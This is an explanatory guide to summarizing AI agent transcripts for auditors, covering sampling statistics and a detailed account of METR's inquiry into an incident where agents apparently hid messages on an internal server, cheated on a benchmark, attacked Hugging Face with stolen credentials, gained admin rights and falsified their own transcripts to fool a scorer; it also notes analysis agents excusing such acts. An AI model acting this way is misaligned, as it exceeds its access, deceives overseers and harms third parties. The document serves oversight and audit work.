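# Summarizing an AI agent's behavior for auditors who cannot watch every episode

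## Why auditors need summaries and what a summary has to answer

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. Most current agents consist of a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor. An auditor is someone outside the team that built the agent, often outside the company, who has to reach a conclusion about how it behaves. The evidence is mostly records of past runs, and there are usually too many to read. A summary is anything that stands in for those records, such as a sample of runs, a set of short clips, a table of counts or a written description.

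This kind of auditing is about to become more common. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. The reading can be daunting even for specialists. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), an outside inquiry into a hacking incident, drew on about 1,300 transcripts. They were so long that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

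Suppose a company has let a coding agent work on its customers' software for some months and has kept the records of 100,000 runs. The auditor has time to read 300 of them in full. At half an hour each, that takes 150 hours, or roughly a month of work. Reading all of them would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years. So the auditor will read 0.3 percent of the runs and must rely on a summary for any conclusions about the other 99,700.

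### The basic terms, in a game and in a coding task

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. The maze game Ms. Pac-Man illustrates it simply. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) used a version of the game to test a method for picking out an agent's most important moments. The player has at most four moves at any point (left, right, up, down). A small pellet is worth 10 points and a power pellet 50. For a short time after eating a power pellet, the player can eat ghosts for 200 points each.

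A state is a complete description of the game at one instant, giving the positions of the player, the ghosts and the remaining pellets. The policy is the rule that determines the agent's move in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states the agent passes through and the moves it makes in them. An episode is one whole game.

The remaining term, the Q-value, puts a price on a move. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, defines it as the return the agent can expect if it starts in state *s*, takes action *a*, and follows its policy from then on:

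$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[R(\tau) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Here π is the policy, τ is a trajectory, and R(τ) is the total reward along it. The action *a* can be one the policy would never choose, so mistakes have Q-values too. Suppose the player is at a junction on its last life, with a ghost just to the left and a power pellet just to the right. Going right earns 50 points immediately. If the agent then eats an average of 1.5 ghosts and 40 small pellets before the game ends, that adds 300 and 400 points, so the Q-value of going right is 750. Going left ends the game, so its Q-value is 0. In an empty corridor, the two directions might have Q-values of 600 and 590, and a viewer would learn little from seeing which one the agent took.

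The same terms fit a coding agent, though less exactly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing such systems, uses the example of an agent that must repair a login flaw triggered by an empty password field. The episode runs from that instruction until the agent stops. The state includes every file on the machine, the running processes and the conversation so far, but the agent has seen only what it has opened. Its actions include reading a file, editing it and running the tests. The policy is the language model and the surrounding software together, since the software controls what the model sees and which tools it can call. An update to either can change the behavior. Q-values exist in principle, since repairing the password check surely leads to a different future than deleting the test that exposes the flaw. But unlike many game-playing agents, a language model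 does not normally come with a table of these values, so an auditor who wants them has to estimate them.

A transcript is the written record of such an episode: the instruction, the agent's messages, its tool calls, their results and, if it was kept, the model's reasoning. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation is in the database. Similarly, a transcript can end with the agent reporting that the login is now secure while an empty password still opens the account. The field uses these terms loosely. OpenAI's guide notes that people also call trajectories episodes, and Anthropic treats "trajectory" as another word for transcript. In an audit, it helps to keep "episode" and "transcript" distinct, because things can happen in an episode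 that its transcript doesn't record.

### What an average score leaves out

An auditor needs to know more than an agent's pass rate. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, mostly reports its results as average pass rates, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains why it no longer relies on them alone. A pass rate shows how often an agent failed, but not why. Two agents with similar rates may differ in how readily they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. A bug in the test might also have lowered the score, or the agent might have scored higher with better prompting or extra tools.

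A pass rate can hide why an agent failed. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a test of nine models on 71 cybersecurity exercises, in each of which the agent has to break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Each model was run ten times on each exercise, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long. Staff who read some of the failed attempts noticed that one model, labeled B4, kept refusing the work. Transcript lengths then gave a rough idea of how often this happened. About 30 percent of B4's transcripts ran to some 800 messages, and 95 percent of the model's own messages in them were variants of an apology for not complying, typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. The pass rate had counted all of these transcripts as failures to solve the exercise. The institute concluded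 that it could not comment on B4's ability at tasks the model had never attempted.

Even the choice of average matters. The institute counted an exercise as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, which is a sensible way to measure what a model *can* do. Anthropic contrasts this with the chance that every attempt succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 42 percent chance of succeeding all three times. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent with customers' code would want the 42 percent figure.

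### Four questions

"How does this agent behave?" is too vague to audit because it covers at least four different questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

Auditors need to know how often a behavior occurs. Suppose the coding agent edits a failing test to make it pass, instead of fixing the faulty code, in 4 percent of episodes. That is 4,000 of the 100,000 episodes, and a random sample of 300 would contain about 12. To show how common the behavior is, the summary has to preserve these proportions, so most of it should describe routine, successful repairs.

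An auditor may need to know whether a behavior ever occurs. Suppose the agent also copied a customer's password to an outside server in 50 of the 100,000 episodes. A random sample of 300 would miss all 50 about 86% of the time, so an auditor worried about this needs to search every episode. After an agent opened a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) on a real public software project during a test, the AI Security Institute reviewed all 122 runs, combining automated scanning with expert reading, to learn whether anything similar had happened elsewhere. One confirmed case is enough to show that a behavior occurs, but showing that it never occurs requires ruling it out in every episode, including any that nobody recorded. The results of a search also can't be used to estimate how often a behavior occurs. If the auditor reads the 300 most suspicious transcripts and finds tampered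 tests in 40, the fraction 40/300 is not an estimate of the rate across all 100,000 episodes, because those transcripts were chosen for being suspicious.

A summary may have to show how two agents differ, for example when the company wants to replace its agent with a newer version and asks the auditor what would change. Comparing separate summaries of each version can miss the differences if the summaries are built from the states where the choice of action matters most. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) explains that two competent agents are likely to rank the same states as most important and choose the same good action in them. Their summaries then look alike even if their policies differ in many other states.

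Amitai and Amir tested the point on 74 people recruited online, using three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. Each participant saw the agents in pairs and had to pick the better player. One group watched a separate summary of each agent, made up of five short clips of its most important moments. The other group watched clips of situations in which the two agents chose differently. The first group struggled, even when one agent scored about twice as much as the other. Some of their written explanations called the best agent indecisive, an impression Amitai and Amir trace to a single clip in which the frog hops back and forth between logs. The second group did significantly better on all three pairs.

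Amitai and Amir had checked beforehand that the method behind the separate summaries helps people tell Frogger agents apart when their skills differ substantially, so the summaries were not bad in themselves. They failed because a method for answering a question about one agent was used to answer a question about two. The participants were lay people watching a simple game, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals reading code, but the reason for the failure does not depend on who is watching.

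A summary may need to help an auditor predict what the agent will do in a new situation, such as when a customer first gives it access to a live database. For this purpose, past episodes matter only for what they reveal about the agent's policy. Amir and Amir describe a summary of a self-driving car that shows only uninterrupted highway driving. If the car has spent nearly all its time on quiet highways, that summary may represent its record accurately and would work well for estimating how the car usually drives. But it would be almost useless for predicting what the car does when another vehicle swerves into its lane.

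### The framework of Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne

The idea that a summary should fit its purpose goes back to the first attempts to define the problem. In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) start from the fact that no one can list what an agent does in every state. A self-driving car's state combines speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the readings of several sensors, and even an experienced driver has never thought about most of the combinations. They propose showing people the agent's behavior in a few carefully selected states, and they divide the job into extracting the states, representing them, and presenting them to a person.

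Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, give the extraction problem a formal statement. From a simulator of the agent, choose a set of state-action pairs

$$T = \langle (s_1,a_1), \ldots, (s_k,a_k) \rangle$$

where *k* is the budget, the number of pairs a person has time to look at. One can also turn the problem around and look for the smallest set that meets some guarantee, such as covering the range of possible states. The candidates for a selection rule include how much the choice of action matters (judged from the Q-values), how varied the selected states are, how likely the agent is to meet them, and where two agents disagree. These rules compete for the same *k* places. A rescue robot's summary, if importance alone decides, may fill up with near-identical escapes from collapsing rubble and leave out fires and poor visibility.

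Representation means the terms used to describe a state to a person. The robot's operator needs a map and the likelihood of a collapse, not the raw sensor readings the robot works from. For the coding agent, the choice might be between 400 messages of terminal output and one line such as "the agent changed the test after its third failure." The line is far quicker to read, but whoever wrote it has decided what counted as a failure and which change was worth mentioning. Presentation, the last part, covers the format (video for a robot, text or charts for an investment program) and what the reader can do with it. Amir and colleagues want users to be able to steer the summary and ask what the agent would do in situations they describe. An auditor would at least want to be able to open the full transcript behind any line.

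Both papers are proposals, and many of their claims about which summary suits which purpose are conjecture. For example, the 2019 paper suggests that showing important states would best reveal an agent's blind spots, while showing how agents differ would be more useful to someone choosing between them. The Frogger experiment later supported the suggestion about choosing between agents.

The framework only partly fits an audit because it takes the agent's strategy as given. It assumes a reader who can run the agent in simulation and has no reason to doubt the results. But the auditor of the 100,000 episodes has stored transcripts and may be unable to rerun anything, and the supplier has an interest in the verdict.

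### The order of work

That difference adds steps at the start and end of the job. The auditor first checks which episodes the record contains, whether the transcripts are complete, and whether anyone, including the agent, could have altered them. The auditor then reads a random sample, which is the simplest basis for estimating rates and also shows what ordinary episodes look like. After that, the auditor can select critical moments and instructive examples, then group episodes by kind of behavior so that rare kinds are not overlooked. It makes sense to have language models read all 100,000 transcripts only after these steps, because the auditor then knows what to ask them and has human readings to check their answers against. The auditor next tests for distortion by the developer or the agent, and finally states which conclusions the evidence supports and for which episodes. All these steps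 share the same 300 full readings, so the auditor should decide which of the four questions matter most before reading any transcripts.

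## How METR checked the record of 1,300 agent transcripts

The 100,000 transcripts an auditor receives are a sampling frame, the list of episodes from which any sample can come. If an episode is missing from the frame, the auditor can't find it by reading the transcripts. In its inquiry into the hacking incident of July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured what its frame left out, found that it was too much, asked for more data and measured again.

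The incident began when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, mostly to look for ways to cheat on the benchmark. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently hoping to learn how the benchmark was scored.

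Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another research organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the agents' behavior and to a fixed period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave that period as July 7 to 13. It formally started on June 26, but virtually every transcript that METR reviewed dates from July 7 or later.

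### Two searches and a copy of the message board

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a wider selection. METR learned on the second visit that OpenAI staff had picked these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, the vulnerabilities exploited, or the outside machine the agents used as a staging ground.

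This is a sensible way to trace an intrusion, but the search depends on what the security team already knows. It can miss an agent that only assigned work or built tools for others, and it will miss any step in the attack that nobody has identified yet. It also distorts proportions, because nearly every transcript it returns will involve Hugging Face. If an auditor used the set to estimate how many agents were concerned with Hugging Face, the result would mostly reflect how the transcripts were selected.

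METR asked for a set chosen by a simple, stated rule. For the third visit, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts of July 7 to 13 for the location of the message board followed by the letters "zz", with which the agents habitually began their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Adding the first set of 285 gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, which implies that roughly 180 were in both sets and about 100 of the first set did not turn up in the second search.

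The advantage of the second rule is that one can work out what it will miss. It misses any agent that communicated only outside the main message board. Another board was running about five hours before the main one, and some agents exchanged files through outside services. The rule also misses agents working on other benchmarks and any agent whose transcript had lost the part where the board appeared.

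The investigators could also compare the transcripts with a copy of the board. On July 20 OpenAI had copied the part of the server that held it, about 20 million entries in all, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". Most of these were fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit the board's short entries. Pieced together, they came to about 6,000 files, alongside some 63,000 ordinary messages and a few thousand more items that METR could not classify with confidence. File fragments made up 87 percent of the "zz" entries, so a random sample of entries would have consisted mostly of fragments, some of them perhaps from the same large file. METR sampled from the ordinary messages instead. With the help of an OpenAI researcher, it also looked into the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing resembling deliberate communication, although most of them seemed to come from agents trying to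 cheat.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

Some agent must have written each message on the board, so a complete set of transcripts should show every message being written. METR first tested this on its second visit. It drew 100 messages at random and judged that 15 of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It then searched the 285 transcripts for the agent that wrote each of the 15, and found it for only three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found it for six.

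Fifteen messages are too few to distinguish 20 percent from 40 percent, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages. About 300 were very clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25 percent of those to the transcripts. Allowing for some matches it had missed, it put the true figure at roughly 30 percent. The transcripts therefore held less than a third of the attack's messages, even though OpenAI had assembled them by looking for the attack.

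For the larger set of 1,300 transcripts, METR drew a new sample of 100 messages. Its analysis agents, which are also language models, found the exact action that had written the message in 93 cases. In six more they found the probable author but not the action, and they could not trace the remaining message to anyone. Five of those six messages dated from periods missing from the transcripts. Three were written after the author's transcript broke off, and two came from a period that was lost when the agent's working environment reset. Those two came from the same agent, whose recorded reasoning shows confusion about messages it did not remember sending.

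METR concluded from these figures that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 percent of it. An auditor needs both kinds of estimate, because the first concerns missing episodes and the second concerns missing parts of episodes. A separate calculation, based on how long the resets lasted, suggested that the resets had wiped out 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board, which is consistent with the other two estimates.

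In the sample of 100 messages, 99 were traced to an author, but the true share could be as low as a little under 95 percent. For the 93 traced to an action, the true share could be anywhere from about 86 to 97 percent. Sampling messages also favors agents that posted often. An agent that posted 500 messages was 500 times as likely to be sampled as one that posted a single message, and an agent that only read the board could not be sampled. The 99 percent is therefore a share of messages, and the share of agents could be lower.

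Completing the record changed the team's understanding of what had happened, as well as the percentages. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that this understanding shifted greatly during the third visit. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, that one agent had coordinated much of the cheating research, and how the projects fitted together. An auditor who carefully read only the 285 transcripts could still have missed much of this.

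### Estimating a total from two records

The same comparison can estimate how many episodes there were in all. Suppose the true number is *N*. One record contains *n*₁ of them, a second contains *n*₂, and *m* appear in both. If an episode's chance of being in the second record has nothing to do with whether it is in the first, then the first record should hold about the same share of the second record's episodes as it holds of all episodes:

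$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Biologists count fish by marking a netful, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next net. METR needed only the equivalent of the marked fraction in that second net, which was 93 out of 100. Its check shows that a random sample of the second record is enough to estimate this fraction.

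Take the coding agent of the 100,000 episodes. The company hands over its archive of transcripts, so *n*₁ is 100,000. The auditor obtains from the customers a list of code changes that carry the agent's signature, draws 500 at random, and finds a matching transcript for 460. If each change comes from a different episode, then

$$N \approx \frac{100{,}000 \times 500}{460} \approx 108{,}700$$

and about 8,700 episodes are missing from the archive. The 40 unmatched changes deserve a look of their own. If 35 of them belong to one customer, the gap probably has a cause, and someone at the company should be able to name it.

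The formula's weak point is its assumption that the two records miss episodes independently. Suppose that another 20,000 episodes crashed before saving either a transcript or a code change. None of the three numbers in the formula would change, so the estimate would stay at 108,700 when the true total was 128,700, and an archive that looked 92 percent complete would really be 78 percent complete. Whenever two records tend to miss the same episodes, their overlap is misleadingly large and the estimated total is too low. Overlooked matches make the estimate too high. If the auditor had failed to recognize 20 of the 460 matching transcripts, the estimate would have risen to about 113,600. METR's first check overlooked matches, as OpenAI showed by finding six authors where METR had found three.

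METR's two records could also both miss the same agents. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the location of the message board, and the 100 messages came from that same board. An agent that communicated only elsewhere would have left no message to sample and no text for the search to match, so the check could have scored 100 out of 100 and still missed it. METR considered the other channels separately. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned communication that went through the package server, which agreed with METR's impression, though METR did not investigate the figure carefully. Scans of the transcripts suggested that channels outside the server carried only a small minority of the relevant traffic. But nearly all those transcripts were in the set because they mentioned the board or the attack, so they were poorly suited to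 finding agents that had used neither. A few hundred transcripts drawn at random from all the ExploitGym runs would have been a better test.

### Entries that did not match what happened

A complete set of transcripts can still be wrong. At least 96 of METR's transcripts, a little over 7 percent, contained entries that an agent had deliberately falsified, so that the recorded command or its result did not match what the agent had run. The agents did this because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, though no such scorer was in use. In the cases METR examined, the agents' recorded reasoning about altering transcripts always concerned this imagined scorer and never a human reader.

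All the falsifications that METR found were small tests and easy to notice, but its readers may have missed subtler ones. The 96 is also a minimum, because the scan that produced it missed several cases that the investigators knew of from elsewhere. An earlier scan for deception had missed the falsified entries entirely. METR argues against large-scale falsification by pointing to the wide gap between small tests and a forgery that leaves no trace. If agents had crossed that gap, one would expect to see some intermediate attempts, and METR looked for these and found none. The argument is reasonable, though it works better for a method that agents develop step by step in shared messages than for one that a single agent hits upon.

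Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, but METR saw no case in which they succeeded. OpenAI produced the transcripts from logs that the agents could not reach, so changes to other logs did not affect what the investigators read. The message board was less well protected. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system running it by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it, and METR had no transcripts from that period to check for deletions. METR thought tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out. In an October post, it argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure. For the coding agent, this means checking whether it could write to its own archive and comparing some of the test results in the transcripts with those on the customers' servers.

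METR also had to check the order of events. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions, so nobody could tell which agent had an idea first. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. To test the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbors. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters, where estimating is easy. OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

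### Letting agents read about agents

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts contain as much text as roughly 10,000 novels. At six hours per novel, reading them would take 60,000 hours, somewhat more than the 50,000 hours that the coding agent's episodes would take. METR's team of three had six days.

So the investigators gave most of the reading to analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed trees of further agents. OpenAI at first allowed the investigators 40 million tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of a word), then 180 million on their second visit and 400 million on their third. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is around $300 per transcript. If the coding agent's episodes were as long, reading all 100,000 this way would cost about $30 million.

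Much of this went into what METR called sweeps. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript piece by piece for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face or thinking of warning a human. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. METR ran twelve sweeps over the full set. Their accuracy was uneven. The sweep about warning humans returned ten hits, of which three to six were real. In all, the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to absorb much of the output from three of the sweeps.

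Some of the errors were ones a careful human assistant would be unlikely to make. One analysis agent left out a large part of the data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR had a model sort messages by project, the model could not reliably distinguish attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories rather than publish numbers they did not believe. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" and describes the output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

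A more worrying fault was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to favor the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that reported this did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the offending agent had obtained approval from the message board. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

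METR saw no outright lie in either account, but it concluded that it might have been too charitable about the agents' motives and too impressed by their teamwork. Reading more transcripts does not average out this kind of error, because the error is in the same direction each time. A second opinion from the same model helps little, because it tends to miss the same things.

The investigators tried to check the analysis agents' work by hand, but each check required a good deal of background. The first real message on the board consisted of seven terms joined by underscores, including a task number and the words "no consumer". To recognize it as a plea for help, a reader had to know that its author was working on a flaw whose output the target program never used. The analysis agents' reports were long and hard to follow, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR had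 to defer substantially to the agents. It noticed no deliberate deception by them but could not rule it out, and about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis.

### How far to trust the findings, and who set the terms

METR still has some good reasons to stand by its main conclusions. By the end it held nearly all the board's traffic and could follow a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it and changed course. The agents reasoned in ordinary language, which the investigators could read. For the most important claims, the investigators had the analysis agents set out their argument and evidence, then did their best to check it by hand. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate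 manually.

Some of the findings are more reliable than others. A person can confirm from a handful of passages that the board existed, that agents used it to attack Hugging Face, and that some transcripts contained falsified entries. The count of 700 attackers depends on a sweep and could be somewhat off. The figures for motives are less reliable. An analysis agent tagged 97 of 100 attackers as seeking information about the scorer, and METR did not have time to inspect the tags in detail. Claims that something rarely happened, such as agents trying to deceive humans, are the least reliable. They rely on scans by a model that had already missed falsified entries and excused a malicious act, and METR says that stronger examples may exist.

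Critics of the investigation objected more to its terms than to its method. OpenAI chose the dates, and its agreement was needed on the questions. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it supplied the data, the computing credits and the model that did the analysis. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident. The critics argued that an inquiry on these terms is not independent, because the company can decline to invite the same people next time.

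METR took no payment, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them broader data after their own checks showed the first set was inadequate. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the removals identified in the report. But METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from future inquiries affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, so agreement between the two reports should not count as independent confirmation.

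The choice of dates probably limited the findings more than any redaction did. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they kept breaking into its own systems after July 13. It also replaced the package server on July 6, which it says wiped the messages agents had left there earlier. METR's completeness figures are percentages of what happened on one board in one week, so they don't show how common such behavior was before or after. Shortly before the inquiry began, METR had published a proposal calling for outside experts to have broad access in such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that this access would include the ability to run the models involved.

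## Reading a random sample to estimate how often something happens

The simplest way to estimate how often the coding agent does something is to read a random sample of episodes and count those in which it happens. Suppose the archive holds all 100,000 episodes, every transcript is complete, and readers never overlook anything. (Real readers do overlook things, which calls for a separate correction.) Then only an unlucky sample can mislead the auditor, who can calculate that risk exactly.

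Sampling at random means using a random number generator to pick from the full list, so that every episode has the same chance of being chosen. AUASB's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2009), an Australian standard for financial auditors, rules out haphazard selection for statistical sampling, where the auditor follows no system but tries to be fair. It also warns that a block of neighboring items, such as one week's episodes, is rarely a suitable sample, because neighbors tend to resemble one another and differ from the rest.

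### The chance of meeting a behavior

Let *p* be the share of episodes in which a behavior occurs. One random episode lacks the behavior with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the agent tampers with tests in 4 percent of episodes, the chance that 300 readings all miss it is about 1 in 200,000. The same calculation gives the 86 percent chance of missing all 50 episodes with a copied password. The formula does not include the size of the archive, so 300 readings from ten million episodes would give as precise an estimate of the rate as 300 from 100,000. AUASB likewise lists population size as having a negligible effect on the sample size an auditor needs.

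The rarer a behavior is, the more episodes the auditor must read to find it. Suppose that only ten of the 100,000 episodes contain the behavior. If the auditor reads a fraction *f* of the archive, the chance of missing a given one of the ten is about 1 − *f*, and the chance of missing all ten is about (1 − *f*)¹⁰. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the chance of missing all ten must be 0.05, so *f* = 0.259. The auditor would have to read about 25,900 episodes, which at half an hour each would take one person six and a half years of full-time work.

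*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 29,956 for the same rate. That figure is for independent draws, where the same episode could come up twice. Allowing repeats makes a trivial difference for 300 readings but matters once the sample is a quarter of the archive.

### What 300 clean readings allow an auditor to claim

If the auditor reads 300 episodes and finds no copied passwords, the best single estimate of the rate is zero, but many other rates could easily have produced the same result. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts in large collections of records, points out that an interval from zero to zero would imply more certainty than the sample supports.

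The usual remedy is to ask how high the rate could be before a clean sample became implausible. Taking "implausible" to mean a chance below 5 percent, the upper bound *p*ᵤ solves

$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05 \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p_u = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For *n* = 300 the bound is 0.99 percent, so up to about 1,000 of the 100,000 episodes could still contain the behavior. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Drug regulators use it to limit how common a side effect could be when it never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

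Financial auditors use nearly the same arithmetic. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates the auditors of American listed companies, and its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives an example in which an auditor can tolerate a control failing 5 percent of the time and finds no failures in 60 items. That result may be enough to accept the control. The formula puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 4.9 percent. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculate that ruling out a 5 percent rate takes just over 59 agent transcripts with no cases found if the reader is perfect, or about 75 if the reader misses a fifth of the cases.

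The 95 percent describes the procedure. An auditor who always used it would state too low a bound in at most 5 percent of audits, but could not tell from the sample whether a given audit was one of them. For example, in one setting of the tests on multi-step tool use in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), all 256 runs failed, although the exact chance of success was 1 in 70, or 1.43 percent. The formula would have given a bound of 1.16 percent, which is too low. The probability of all 256 runs failing was 2.5 percent.

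Kaur measures how much a clean sample should change an auditor's mind by comparing the chance of a clean result at one rate with its chance at half that rate. A clean sample of 300 readings cuts the odds of a 1 percent rate, relative to a 0.5 percent rate, by a factor of 4.5. It cuts the odds that password copying occurred in 50 episodes rather than 25 by only 7 percent, so the auditor would know little more about the password copying than before.

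### Intervals for counts above zero

When the auditor does find cases, the same reasoning gives both an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5 percent chance of finding that many cases or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5 percent chance of finding that many or more. This range is called a Clopper-Pearson interval. It is described as exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of the bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when rates are close to zero.

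| Cases in 300 readings | Best estimate | 95 percent interval | Episodes out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.01% to 1.8% | 8 to 1,840 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% | 210 to 2,890 |
| 12 | 4% | 2.1% to 6.9% | 2,080 to 6,880 |
| 30 | 10% | 6.8% to 14.0% | 6,800 to 14,000 |

Twelve cases of test tampering in 300 episodes show that the problem is neither negligible nor universal. They would not be enough to tell whether a new version of the agent, with nine cases in 300 episodes, had improved. With only one case, the highest plausible frequency would be more than 200 times the lowest.

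Some of the transcripts an auditor draws may not open. The PCAOB tells auditors that they should ordinarily count such items as failures of the control. If five of the 300 transcripts are corrupt and the other 295 are clean, this raises the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0 to 3.5 percent. The rule is harsh, but replacing the five with new draws would make a company look better than it should if its worst transcripts were the corrupt ones.

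### Reading more of the episodes that matter most

Giving every episode an equal chance of selection is sometimes a poor use of 300 readings. Suppose the agent had high permissions, such as the right to change a customer's live systems, in 5,000 of the 100,000 episodes. A simple random sample would contain about 15 of these, too few to learn much about the episodes in which the agent could do the most damage.

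Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the archive into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The auditor might read 100 high-permission episodes and 200 ordinary ones. If the auditor finds no instances of the behavior in either sample, the 95 percent bounds for the two groups are as follows.

| Group | Readings in proportion to size | Episodes possibly affected | Readings under the 100/200 split | Episodes possibly affected |
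|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 high-permission | 15 | about 900 | 100 | about 150 |
| 95,000 ordinary | 285 | about 990 | 200 | about 1,410 |

The split reduces what could be hidden among the high-permission episodes by a factor of six, and raises it among the ordinary ones by less than half. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a high-permission case would be. (Each bound holds with 95 percent confidence, so the two together hold with only about 90 percent.)

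The danger comes when the auditor puts the groups back together. Suppose the auditor finds tampered tests in 12 of the 100 high-permission episodes and 7 of the 200 ordinary ones. Dividing 19 by 300 gives 6.3 percent, which is wrong because the sample contains far too many high-permission episodes. Each high-permission reading represents 5,000/100 = 50 episodes and each ordinary reading represents 95,000/200 = 475, so the estimated total is

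$$12\times 50 + 7\times 475 = 3{,}925$$

or 3.9 percent of the archive. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, has the same rule in FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). Results from one stratum apply only to that stratum, and the auditor projects each one separately before combining them. The overall estimate is slightly less precise than a simple random sample would have given, with a standard error of 1.25 percentage points instead of 1.12.

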